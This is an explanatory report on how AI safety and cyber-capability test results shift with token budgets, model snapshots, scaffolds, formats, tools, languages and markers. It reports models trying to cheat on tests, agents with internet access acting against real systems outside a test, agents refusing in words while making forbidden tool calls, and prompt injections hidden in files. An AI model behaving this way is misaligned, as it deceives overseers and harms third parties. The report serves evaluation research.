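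The UK AISI deliberately limits the computing budget when it estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of hacking task (measured by the time a human expert would need) that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the tests allow only 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. In February 2026, it estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, faster than its earlier estimate of every 8 months. Since newer models gain the most from extra tokens, this trend probably understates how fast capability is growing for users with larger budgets.

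A token limit can also create a difference between models that disappears with a larger budget. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When the institute removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

Older government reports often leave out the details needed to judge how computing budgets affected scores. In late 2024 the UK institute published pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with 47 hacking puzzles. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed how published evaluations describe their set-ups and found that neither report gave a limit on tokens, time or cost, or the number of runs each model made per puzzle. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a model failed a puzzle because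 it lacked the ability or because it ran out of budget. Of the 61 sources in the survey, 42 gave no token budget. By April 2026 the institute was publishing the budget and number of runs with its puzzle results.

### The two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers keep training a model until shortly before release, and sometimes afterwards, so testers get a snapshot, or checkpoint, of the model as it stood on a particular day. The UK AISI tested two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and got noticeably different results.

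The earlier model was the first to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range and never properly reached the rest.

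AISI then received a newer snapshot, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, and was the first model to solve both ranges. AISI said that later versions of the same model "can also meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities".

With only ten attempts each, two equally capable models would differ by at least as much as 3 and 6 successes more than a third of the time, so The Last Ones alone does not prove that the newer snapshot was better. The Cooling Tower result and evidence from outside the institute make it more likely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an "early" version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, from a much stronger "April" version, which Anthropic gave to participants in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme for the model. Some testers had run their benchmarks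 on the early version, and people who relied on those results argued that Mythos was hardly better than GPT-5.5. They were right about the early version, but customers received the April version.

The newer snapshot also passed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which matched the earlier snapshot but fell below the newer one. An official who had only the earlier results might have concluded that the two models were equally capable and that no tested model could yet complete Cooling Tower.

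Capability scores from an early snapshot are probably too low more often than too high, because developers rarely release a version that has become worse at the things they are trying to improve. There is no similar rule of thumb for propensity or safeguards, since late training may make a model more or less honest, and a developer can change safeguards up to the day of release. A report on a pre-release test should therefore identify the snapshot and its date, and somebody should repeat at least a small part of the test on the version that customers get. A handful of new attempts on Cooling Tower would probably have included a success, which would have been enough to reveal the change in Mythos.

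### Scores that are too low, and targets that are too easy

A tester with a limited budget and a simple scaffold understates what a skilled user could get from a model. Attackers can buy more tokens, write better software around the model and try again the next day, and they do not need to be rich to do so. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for The Last Ones, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. AISI reported in April that the first Mythos snapshot was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably have kept improving with more. In May it added that its time-horizon tests understate what models can do because they use a 2.5-million-token limit and a simple scaffold.

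Testers therefore treat a capability score as a lower bound. If a model completes an attack in 6 of 10 attempts, somebody with more resources should be able to do at least as well with that version on that network. This assumes that the successes did not come from cheating, which all five models tried in a UK AISI study, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported. It also assumes that the user would get the same feedback as in the test. This is often reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. It is much less reasonable for a medical question, where nobody tells the user which of several answers is correct.

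The choice of target can cause the opposite error and overstate a model's capability. In The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to a small, weakly defended network. AISI says that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. A model could keep trying noisy attacks until one worked, while a real company might have disconnected it after the first. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

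These two errors do not cancel out. A larger budget might raise a model's success rate on The Last Ones from 6 in 10 to 9 in 10, but with either score, its success rate against a bank whose security staff respond to alarms at night could be close to zero or high. Extra tokens may also help less against defenders than on an undefended range, because a longer attack gives defenders more chances to notice it. The measured score is a lower bound only for the tested network and others that are no harder to attack.

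The institute has since made the target harder. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, together with the security firm SpecterOps. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both of these OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

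| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

This is much stronger evidence than The Last Ones that a model can get into a reasonably secure network, because the models had to find routes that the builders had not put there. The generous budget also hid a difference between the two Astra models, which had equal success rates. If the institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra would have failed in more than half. A full curve of success against time or tokens would show that both models can do the job and that one does it for less than half the money.

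Zero Energy does not fully reproduce a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The published times may therefore be too short, though it is hard to say by how much. The institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November with its cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the product.

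In April the institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but its ranges still lacked defenders in the summer, according to a page from that time. Other work partly fills this gap. *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from the AI security testing company Irregular, sets models against copies of real systems with their defences in place. Every run starts from the same configuration, so results are comparable between models. The institute's own staff have also spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a defended test version of their research platform. AISI reported that they found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But they were working as defenders on a system they ran themselves, which is much easier than breaking in from outside while someone tries to stop the attack.

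Making tests more realistic can also make them less safe. AISI gave models open internet access in some tests because a human attacker would have it, and in the summer of 2026 a few AI agents used that access to act against real people and systems outside the test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring. If a later model scores lower on a task where open internet access helps, the new controls may be the reason.

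## Safety scores when the format, the surrounding software or the tools change

A bigger token budget or a newer snapshot changes how much a model can do in a test. Propensity scores, such as how often a model gives a biased answer or agrees with whatever the user believes, also depend on how the questions are asked and on the scaffold, the software between the question and the model. Most safety benchmarks send one question at a time, usually with multiple-choice answers, to a model with no scaffold or tools. Operators mostly give models open-ended requests, often through a scaffold and with access to tools.

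### The scaffolding study

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras of Harvard University, compares how the same models answer the same questions with and without a scaffold. Gringras preregistered the study, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The latest version dates from October 2026, but the six models are from February: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. They took four benchmarks:

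- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. For example, a passage might mention an old and a young job applicant and ask which of them struggled with the computer. If the passage doesn't say, the right answer is "unknown".
- TruthfulQA (817 questions) asks about common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 requests together) mix dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. A model should refuse only the dangerous ones.
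- The sycophancy test (500 questions) has a user express views and then ask for the model's opinion. An answer that agrees with the user counts as sycophantic, even if the model would have given it anyway.

Each model answered every question in four ways. In the direct call, it received the question and replied. In ReAct, it could reason, use a tool and read the result, repeating this up to five times. Its only tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the question itself, and it used one in about a quarter of cases. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, looking mainly for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements, and the first copy could then revise its answer once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, separate calls answered the parts, and a final call combined the results.

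This produced 62,808 answers, and Gringras analysed 60,112 of them. Most of the rest were sycophancy answers that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro by mistake, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

On average, models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores within 2 percentage points of each other as practically equivalent, and both ReAct and the critic met that standard. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

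The averages hide larger changes on individual benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Safe answers, direct call | Change with ReAct (pp) | Change with critic (pp) | Change with map-reduce (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | -0.2 | -7.6 | -8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | -19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | -5.2 | -0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

The critic's average effect looks harmless only because gains on other benchmarks partly offset a large loss on BBQ. The loss came from questions whose passage contained the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose slightly, so the loss does not reflect a rise in prejudice. The critic apparently made the models so cautious about bias that they answered "unknown" even when the passage gave the answer.

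A follow-up experiment with 600 of the questions supports this explanation. Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions for reviewing the answer. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22 points (Mistral). Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six. An operator who adds a well-meant but aggressively worded review step may therefore change a model's behaviour more than one who adds several neutrally worded steps.

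### How map-reduce loses the answer options

In the example of the two job applicants, map-reduce works roughly like this:

1. The software sends the model the passage, the question and the three possible answers, and asks it to divide the task into smaller questions.
2. The model writes up to three smaller questions, such as what the passage reveals about each applicant. It almost always leaves out the answer options.
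3. A separate call answers each smaller question without seeing the original. These calls, known as workers, don't know that "unknown" was one of the choices, so they may guess.
4. A final call receives the original question with its options, along with the workers' answers, and picks a letter. By this point the workers may have settled on one of the applicants.

Gringras traced this in 150 runs. Half of the original questions contained answer options, but only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers included them. Words from the benchmark's general instructions reached every worker.

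Gringras tested whether the missing options caused the lower scores by adding them back to every worker's input for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of Llama 4's 7.5-point loss. The missing options therefore explain much of the loss for most of the models, though the added text also told workers to consider the options, and that instruction may itself have helped.

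Splitting the work between several calls does little harm if each call includes the whole question. In a separate experiment, three calls each received the full question and a fourth combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, this gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100, the same number as the direct call. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building scaffolds, has a version of map-reduce that also gives each worker the original question. It lowered DeepSeek's score by 4 points on 50 BBQ questions, compared with 28 points for the study's own version.

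The figure of 7.3 points is therefore not a forecast for real use, where customers rarely give a model lettered answers to choose from. But a scaffold could drop other information in the same way, such as a patient's allergy or a manager's instruction not to contact a client. The harm depends on what the scaffold drops, which an operator can check by reading the input to each model call.

### Multiple-choice and open questions

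The missing options raise the question of how much the format matters in itself. Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | -1.0 |
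| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | -9.2 |

Models looked safer but less knowledgeable with open questions than with multiple-choice ones. MMLU is probably easier in multiple-choice form because a model can recognise an answer that it could not have produced. Some of the MMLU gap arose because three of the 50 open questions still referred to answer options that had been removed. Without those three questions, the gap in direct calls falls from 8.8 to 6 points.

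The two formats also differed in scoring. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the open answers against criteria specific to each benchmark. A lenient judge could produce part of the gap even if the models behaved the same way in both formats. An AI audit of 30 open BBQ answers found no sign of leniency, but the sample was small, and Gringras says that re-marking by humans who don't know the original scores would be a stronger check. The differences of 5 to 20 points on the safety benchmarks therefore cannot be attributed to the question format alone.

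The format can change whether a model passes a threshold, which may matter more to an official than why the scores differ. If passing required at least 95% correct answers on BBQ, GPT-5.2 (90.0%) and Llama 4 (94.2%) would fail the multiple-choice version, but all five models would pass the open one. The ranking of models can change too. On the sycophancy test, where a higher score means less sycophancy, GPT-5.2 ranked first in the multiple-choice version, with 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus ranked first in the open version, with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

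Scoring errors can be larger than format effects. In a side test of commercial scaffolds, a program that searched responses for the chosen letter mistook the word "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that..." for an answer. This error inflated the gap between two scaffolds to 48 points, and the gap fell to 15 once Gringras fixed the program. An earlier version of the study, which used keywords to detect refusals, found that one scaffold made DeepSeek 14.2 points worse on borderline requests. With an LLM judge, the change was +3.6 points.

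### Differences between models

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce barely changed the average but had opposite effects on different models. The table shows the share of answers that did not side with the user.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
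| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

Opus lost 16.8 points with map-reduce and Llama 4 gained 18.8. One possible reason is that models differ in what they pass on to the workers. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in half of its sets of smaller questions, while Llama 4 did so in only a quarter. When Opus mentioned them, it resisted the user 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when it left them out. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the pattern does not prove that the mentions caused the sycophancy.

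The five models rank in the same order with the direct call, ReAct and the critic. With map-reduce, Opus drops from first to third, and the rank correlation with the direct call is only 0.5. A buyer who chose Opus for its direct-call score would therefore not have the top-ranked model when using map-reduce.

Gringras also calculated how much each factor contributes to the variation in all 60,112 results. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of it, because the four tests differ so much in difficulty, with average direct scores from 34% to 91%. The scaffold explains only 0.5%, because three of the four set-ups have similar averages and gains for some models cancel out losses for others. Scaffolds can still matter a lot for individual models. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score, for example, varied by 47.5 points depending on the scaffold.

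The reliability coefficient, G, for ranking models by average safety score is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be worthless or very reliable. The interval is wide mainly because only five models had complete results. Leaving out the sycophancy test raises the estimate to 0.58, and a method that can include Gemini gives 0.37, both with similarly wide intervals. The study has not shown that the combined score is unreliable, but its reliability is so uncertain that an official should not approve a model on that score alone.

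A low G would also be weak evidence about scaffolds in particular, because about 59% of the variance in this analysis comes from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. That is a reason to report bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal separately, but it does not mean that the ranking of models on any one of these properties changes with the scaffold. The ranking on sycophancy mostly stayed the same across scaffolds.

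Gringras notes several limitations of the study. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested, so the set-up may have suited it in ways that are hard to detect. Excluding Opus from the results reduces the effect of map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points. The scaffolds were simple defaults, and ReAct had no access to the web or outside data, so its near-zero effect may not hold for commercial agents. The tests cover everyday properties such as bias, but not dangerous capabilities or deliberate deception. Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software that a different model has helped to build.

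### Refusing in words and refusing in action

An agent that can look up records or send payments may do harm regardless of what it tells the user. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse a request in writing also avoid carrying it out with tools. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and law, and asked for things that the rules of each field forbid, such as the personal records of patients in a drug trial. Most requests used a known trick for getting around a model's refusals. The researchers tested each request with neutral instructions, with a reminder to check that every action was authorised, and with encouragement to use tools freely. They collected 17,420 results in February 2026, including results from harmless requests for comparison.

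The share of runs without any forbidden tool call depended heavily on the instructions:

| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Even with the safety reminder, models made a forbidden call but refused in their final message in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of the 266 runs that ended in a refusal. A test based only on its replies would have counted all 266 runs as safe.

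Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. The scoring used the model's last message, after all tool calls had finished, so a model that opened a file, realised what it contained and declined to share it was counted as refusing in words but still acting. Opening the file may still be a breach, but the user doesn't receive its contents. The rules were also strict. In most of the fields, they treated any call to a tool that reads sensitive data as forbidden. On legitimate requests, they wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's.

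Claude's lead comes mostly from using tools less. With neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Lower tool use also explains why DeepSeek's safety improved when it was encouraged to use tools, since for unknown reasons it then used them less. An operator whose agent has to consult a database for every customer should therefore not expect Claude's 80% safety rate.

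Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made this comparison more directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: a request in ordinary chat, the same request with tools available, and a version with tools and added pressure. Half of the requests were harmful. Twenty fixed rules, such as one against placing a trade without an approval number, determined whether a tool call was unsafe. For each of five openly available models, the researchers counted how often the model made an unsafe call when it had tools, using only the harmful requests it had refused in chat.

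| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat | The same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |

Refusal rates in chat did not predict which model acted most safely. Qwen refused almost as often as Llama but made by far the most unsafe tool calls, and the rank correlation between refusing in chat and avoiding unsafe calls was about -0.1. With only five models, that figure is very uncertain, but a strong positive relationship would probably have been visible. As in *Mind the GAP*, part of the difference between models comes from how often they use tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all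 of those calls were unsafe.

Safety reminders helped here too, but more with Gemma than with Qwen. On requests each model had refused in chat, they cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3% and Qwen's from 63% to 39%. The experiment cannot show that the tools caused the unsafe behaviour, because the prompts with tools also named the tools and asked the model to use them. The models are also much smaller than those governments test before release, and the researchers recorded only the first tool call each model proposed, without carrying it out.

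#### Training on written refusals

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examined whether refusing in words is related to refusing in action by testing whether teaching a model to write refusals changes its tool calls. The study used seven small open models that could fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. Before any extra training, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests answered with plain refusals and 80 harmless ones answered normally, with no tool calls in the training data.

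In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for 95% to 99% of harmless requests. The training clearly carried over to a kind of behaviour it did not include, but roughly 30% to 50% of harmful requests still led to a call. The other four models did not give a clean result, because two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one produced garbled tool calls, and one became noticeably less willing to help with harmless tasks. Nawal and colleagues treat the result as a pilot because they used one training recipe and one run per model.

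Gupta and colleagues found a similar partial connection inside their models. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing in chat. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Unsafe calls were more likely when it was weak. Restoring it to its normal strength prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma and 13% to 34% in the other four models, mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool at all.

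Counting only tool calls can mislead as well. In Nawal and colleagues' experiments, Mistral 7B fetched the page for just 7.8% of harmful requests, which made it look like the safest model. But it often gave a harmful answer from memory instead, and 67.2% of all its responses were harmful. Testers therefore have to score both what an agent writes and what it does, on the same runs.

### Access route and prompt language

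Two testers can get different results from the same model just because they reach it through different software. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two defensible options and no right answer. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times, replying only with the letter A or B. The researchers swapped the options in half of the trials so that a preference for either letter would cancel out. They then scored how decisive each model was, from 0 if it split evenly on every dilemma to 1 if it always chose the same option within each dilemma.

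Through Anthropic's command-line program, Claude Opus 4.8 picked the same letter on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, whichever option stood behind it. Swapping the options made these answers look balanced, so the model scored 0.34 and appeared undecided. When the researchers sent the questions directly to Anthropic's programming interface, the score rose to 0.66. With extended reasoning switched on, it was 0.64, and Opus stuck to one letter on only 4 dilemmas, no more than an undecided model would by chance.

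The route also affected refusals. Opus declined to choose in 10.3% of trials through the direct interface and never through the command-line program. The refusals disappeared when the researchers added typical agent instructions to the direct interface. A tester who never sees the instructions that such a program adds could easily attribute their effect to the model. Other models' answers differed less between the two routes that the researchers compared in most detail. GPT-5.5 gave nearly identical answers through both, but its answers shifted considerably through a third.

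Switching the language from Korean to English changed the probability of choosing a given option by an average of 20 percentage points, and each of the eight models compared reversed its choice on two to six dilemmas.

The order of the models was more stable than their scores. Through the command-line program, the four Anthropic models ranked from least to most decisive were Opus (0.34), Sonnet (0.48), Haiku (0.77) and Fable (0.79). Through the direct interface, only Haiku (0.85) and Fable (0.83) swapped places. Haiku was more decisive than Opus through every route and in both languages. This resembles the sycophancy results, where most changes of scaffold did not change the ranking. But this result covers very few models, and decisiveness, meaning how firmly a model prefers one option in a dilemma, is not a measure of safety.

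### Whether every configuration needs its own test

Gringras concludes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that testing each scaffold configuration is a minimum requirement. If that means every configuration, nobody could do it before a model's release. The main study already has 96 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold. Testing each with three sets of instructions, two question formats and two languages would raise the total to 1,152, and operators will use many more configurations that do not exist yet.

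Testers can afford the computing needed to run short questions in every combination. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 for their whole experiment, less than a cent per run. At that price, 500 runs of each of the 1,152 combinations would cost about $4,000, or several times as much with expensive models and scaffolds that make many calls. Writing realistic scenarios, building simulated tools and checking the scoring would cost far more. Long tasks also cost much more to run. It typically cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to get through the UK AISI's Zero Energy network, and at that price ten runs of each combination would cost about $1.9 million.

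Testing all 1,152 combinations with only 500 questions each could also leave an official with a long list of apparent problems and little idea which ones are real. If the normal score is 90%, a tester has an 80% chance of noticing a fall of 5.8 points in any one set-up, and will often miss a smaller one. Even if none of the combinations made any difference, the usual 5% significance test would still produce about 58 false alarms.

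The small average effects are a reasonable basis for setting priorities. ReAct, which gave the model the full question, changed each model's average score by less than 3 points. An operator who uses a similarly simple scaffold and only wants to choose between models can probably rely on the direct results. The averages are a much weaker basis for an operator who must keep one property under a fixed limit, since even ReAct lowered the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 5.2 points.

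Testers can look in advance for the causes of the largest changes: a scaffold that dropped part of the question, instructions to be suspicious, a different answer format, and access to tools. Gringras's specific recommendations are therefore more modest than the general conclusion: developers should report safety scores in both formats, test agents with at least one scaffold that breaks up the question, and check how much of the original instructions reaches each call. Gringras rates the cost of the first and third as low and of the second as medium.

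A new test is most clearly needed when a model gets access to tools. After the other changes, the old scores often still ranked the models at least roughly, but refusals in chat barely predicted which of the five open models would act safely with tools. A government can test for safe tool use before release with simulated tools and a few typical sets of instructions. An operator can then repeat a few hundred of the runs with its own instructions and tools, and again whenever it changes them.

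## The same tests run by several governments

A model's test score depends partly on how the laboratory worded the instructions, how its software read the answers, and how strictly it marked them. If the same laboratory repeats the test, it repeats those choices. If several laboratories give the same model the same questions, differences in score larger than chance would produce must come from how they tested the model or from the computers they ran it on.

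Governments make such comparisons through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network took its new name at a meeting in San Diego, where the UK became coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

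In the first joint exercise, a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and got results more than 5 points apart. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the institutes compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted final answers and in their token limits. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

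On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the British institute got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the Americans 82.7. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. All three scores are valid, but they measure the model under different conditions, so an official who saw only one could misjudge its performance by almost 10 points.

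The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The exercise used conversations, without tools.

### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise moved on to agents. The network published the first results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and the full report followed in January 2026. Eight of the ten members took part through their institutes and the EU through the European Commission, but the US did not take part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, stress that the exercise aimed more to improve testing methods than to rate the models, which they identify only by letters. The models are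 also now well over a year old, so their scores matter less than the methods.

Singapore led the first half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents: Model A, a larger one whose developer keeps it closed, and Model B, a smaller open one. Each attempted 156 tasks in English and in translations into eight other languages. The tasks were of three types:

- In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed only by refusing outright.
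- In 38, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if the hidden instruction failed, but not if it refused the user's request.
- In 25, a harmless request was vague or risky, such as posting a list of tweets of which one contained a password. The agent had to complete the task safely or ask for clarification.

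People fluent in each language marked the results. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed.

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Japanese | about 52% | about 25% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin | about 39% | about 27% |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% |

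(The Japanese and Mandarin figures combine the published results for each type of task. The Telugu figures come from the reported gap to English and the lowest rates in the exercise.)

Model A did better than Model B in every language, so their ranking carried over from one language to another. The rates did not carry over, and with a pass mark of 50%, Model A would pass in four languages and fail in five. English was Model A's best language but only about average for Model B, so testers could not have predicted from one model's results where the other would do badly.

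Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Each model attempted each task once, and with 156 tasks a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The gaps between English and Telugu for Model A and between English and Korean are much too large to be due to chance. The Korean team compared 239 pairs of results, of which 50 were a pass in English and a failure in Korean, and only 9 were the reverse.

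A lower pass rate can reflect poor skills rather than weaker safeguards, because an agent that tried a harmless task and could not operate its tools also failed. In Telugu, Model A failed for technical reasons in about 14% of the leak tasks, compared with 1.3% in English. Poor skills can also make a model look safer. Both models resisted some attacks better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team suspected this was because the models were less able to follow hidden instructions written in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

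### Disagreement between markers

Each institute marked mainly its own language, so the effect of the language is hard to separate from that of the marker. On the 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, Model A's pass rate was 100% in Kiswahili, 31% in English, 23% in Japanese and 8% in Mandarin. This range could reflect the model, the translation, or markers' different ideas of what counts as resisting an attack. Agents often copied a hidden instruction as ordinary text without acting on it, and markers had to decide how to mark that.

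Several teams used English results for comparison, and the differences between their figures suggest that marking affects the scores. For the 25 vague or risky requests, the Japanese chapter gives Model B a pass rate of 28% in English and the Australian chapter gives 12%. Model A's overall rate in English is 57.1%, 59.5% or 60%, depending on the chapter. The chapters do not explain these differences, but the teams may have differed in how they treated runs that nobody could classify. Seah and colleagues report that some markers forced every run into a pass or a fail, while others more readily chose "not applicable". If two teams had marked the same runs in every language, the exercise could have measured how much of each score depended on the marker.

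Two LLM judges also marked every run. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Model C, a large closed model, disagreed with the human markers in about 23% of cases on average. Model D, a smaller open model that officially supports only English, disagreed with them in about 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the human markers. In one case, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

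A judge can get the overall pass rate right and still make serious errors. In the Japanese team's analysis of Model A's English results, an LLM judge passed 66% of the harmful requests, while human markers passed 49%. It passed only 26% of the tasks with hidden instructions, compared with 66% for the human markers. These errors cancel out, so both the judge and the human markers would pass 88 of the 156 tasks.

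An LLM judge's accuracy also varies with the model it is judging. On fraud tasks in Kiswahili, Model D's judgments differed from people's on 22% of Model A's runs and 53% of Model B's. An LLM judge can therefore distort a comparison between two models even when the tasks and scoring rules are the same for both.

#### What the simulated tools left out

The agents used 132 simulated tools, some adapted from public test sets and others written from scratch. The tools imitated real actions without carrying them out, so the agents could not accidentally affect a real bank account or website. But the simulated tools were less flexible than real ones. For example, a simulated search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept the real site's search commands, so agents that used those commands made no progress. Translators also sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the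 matching tool, which made the tool fail.

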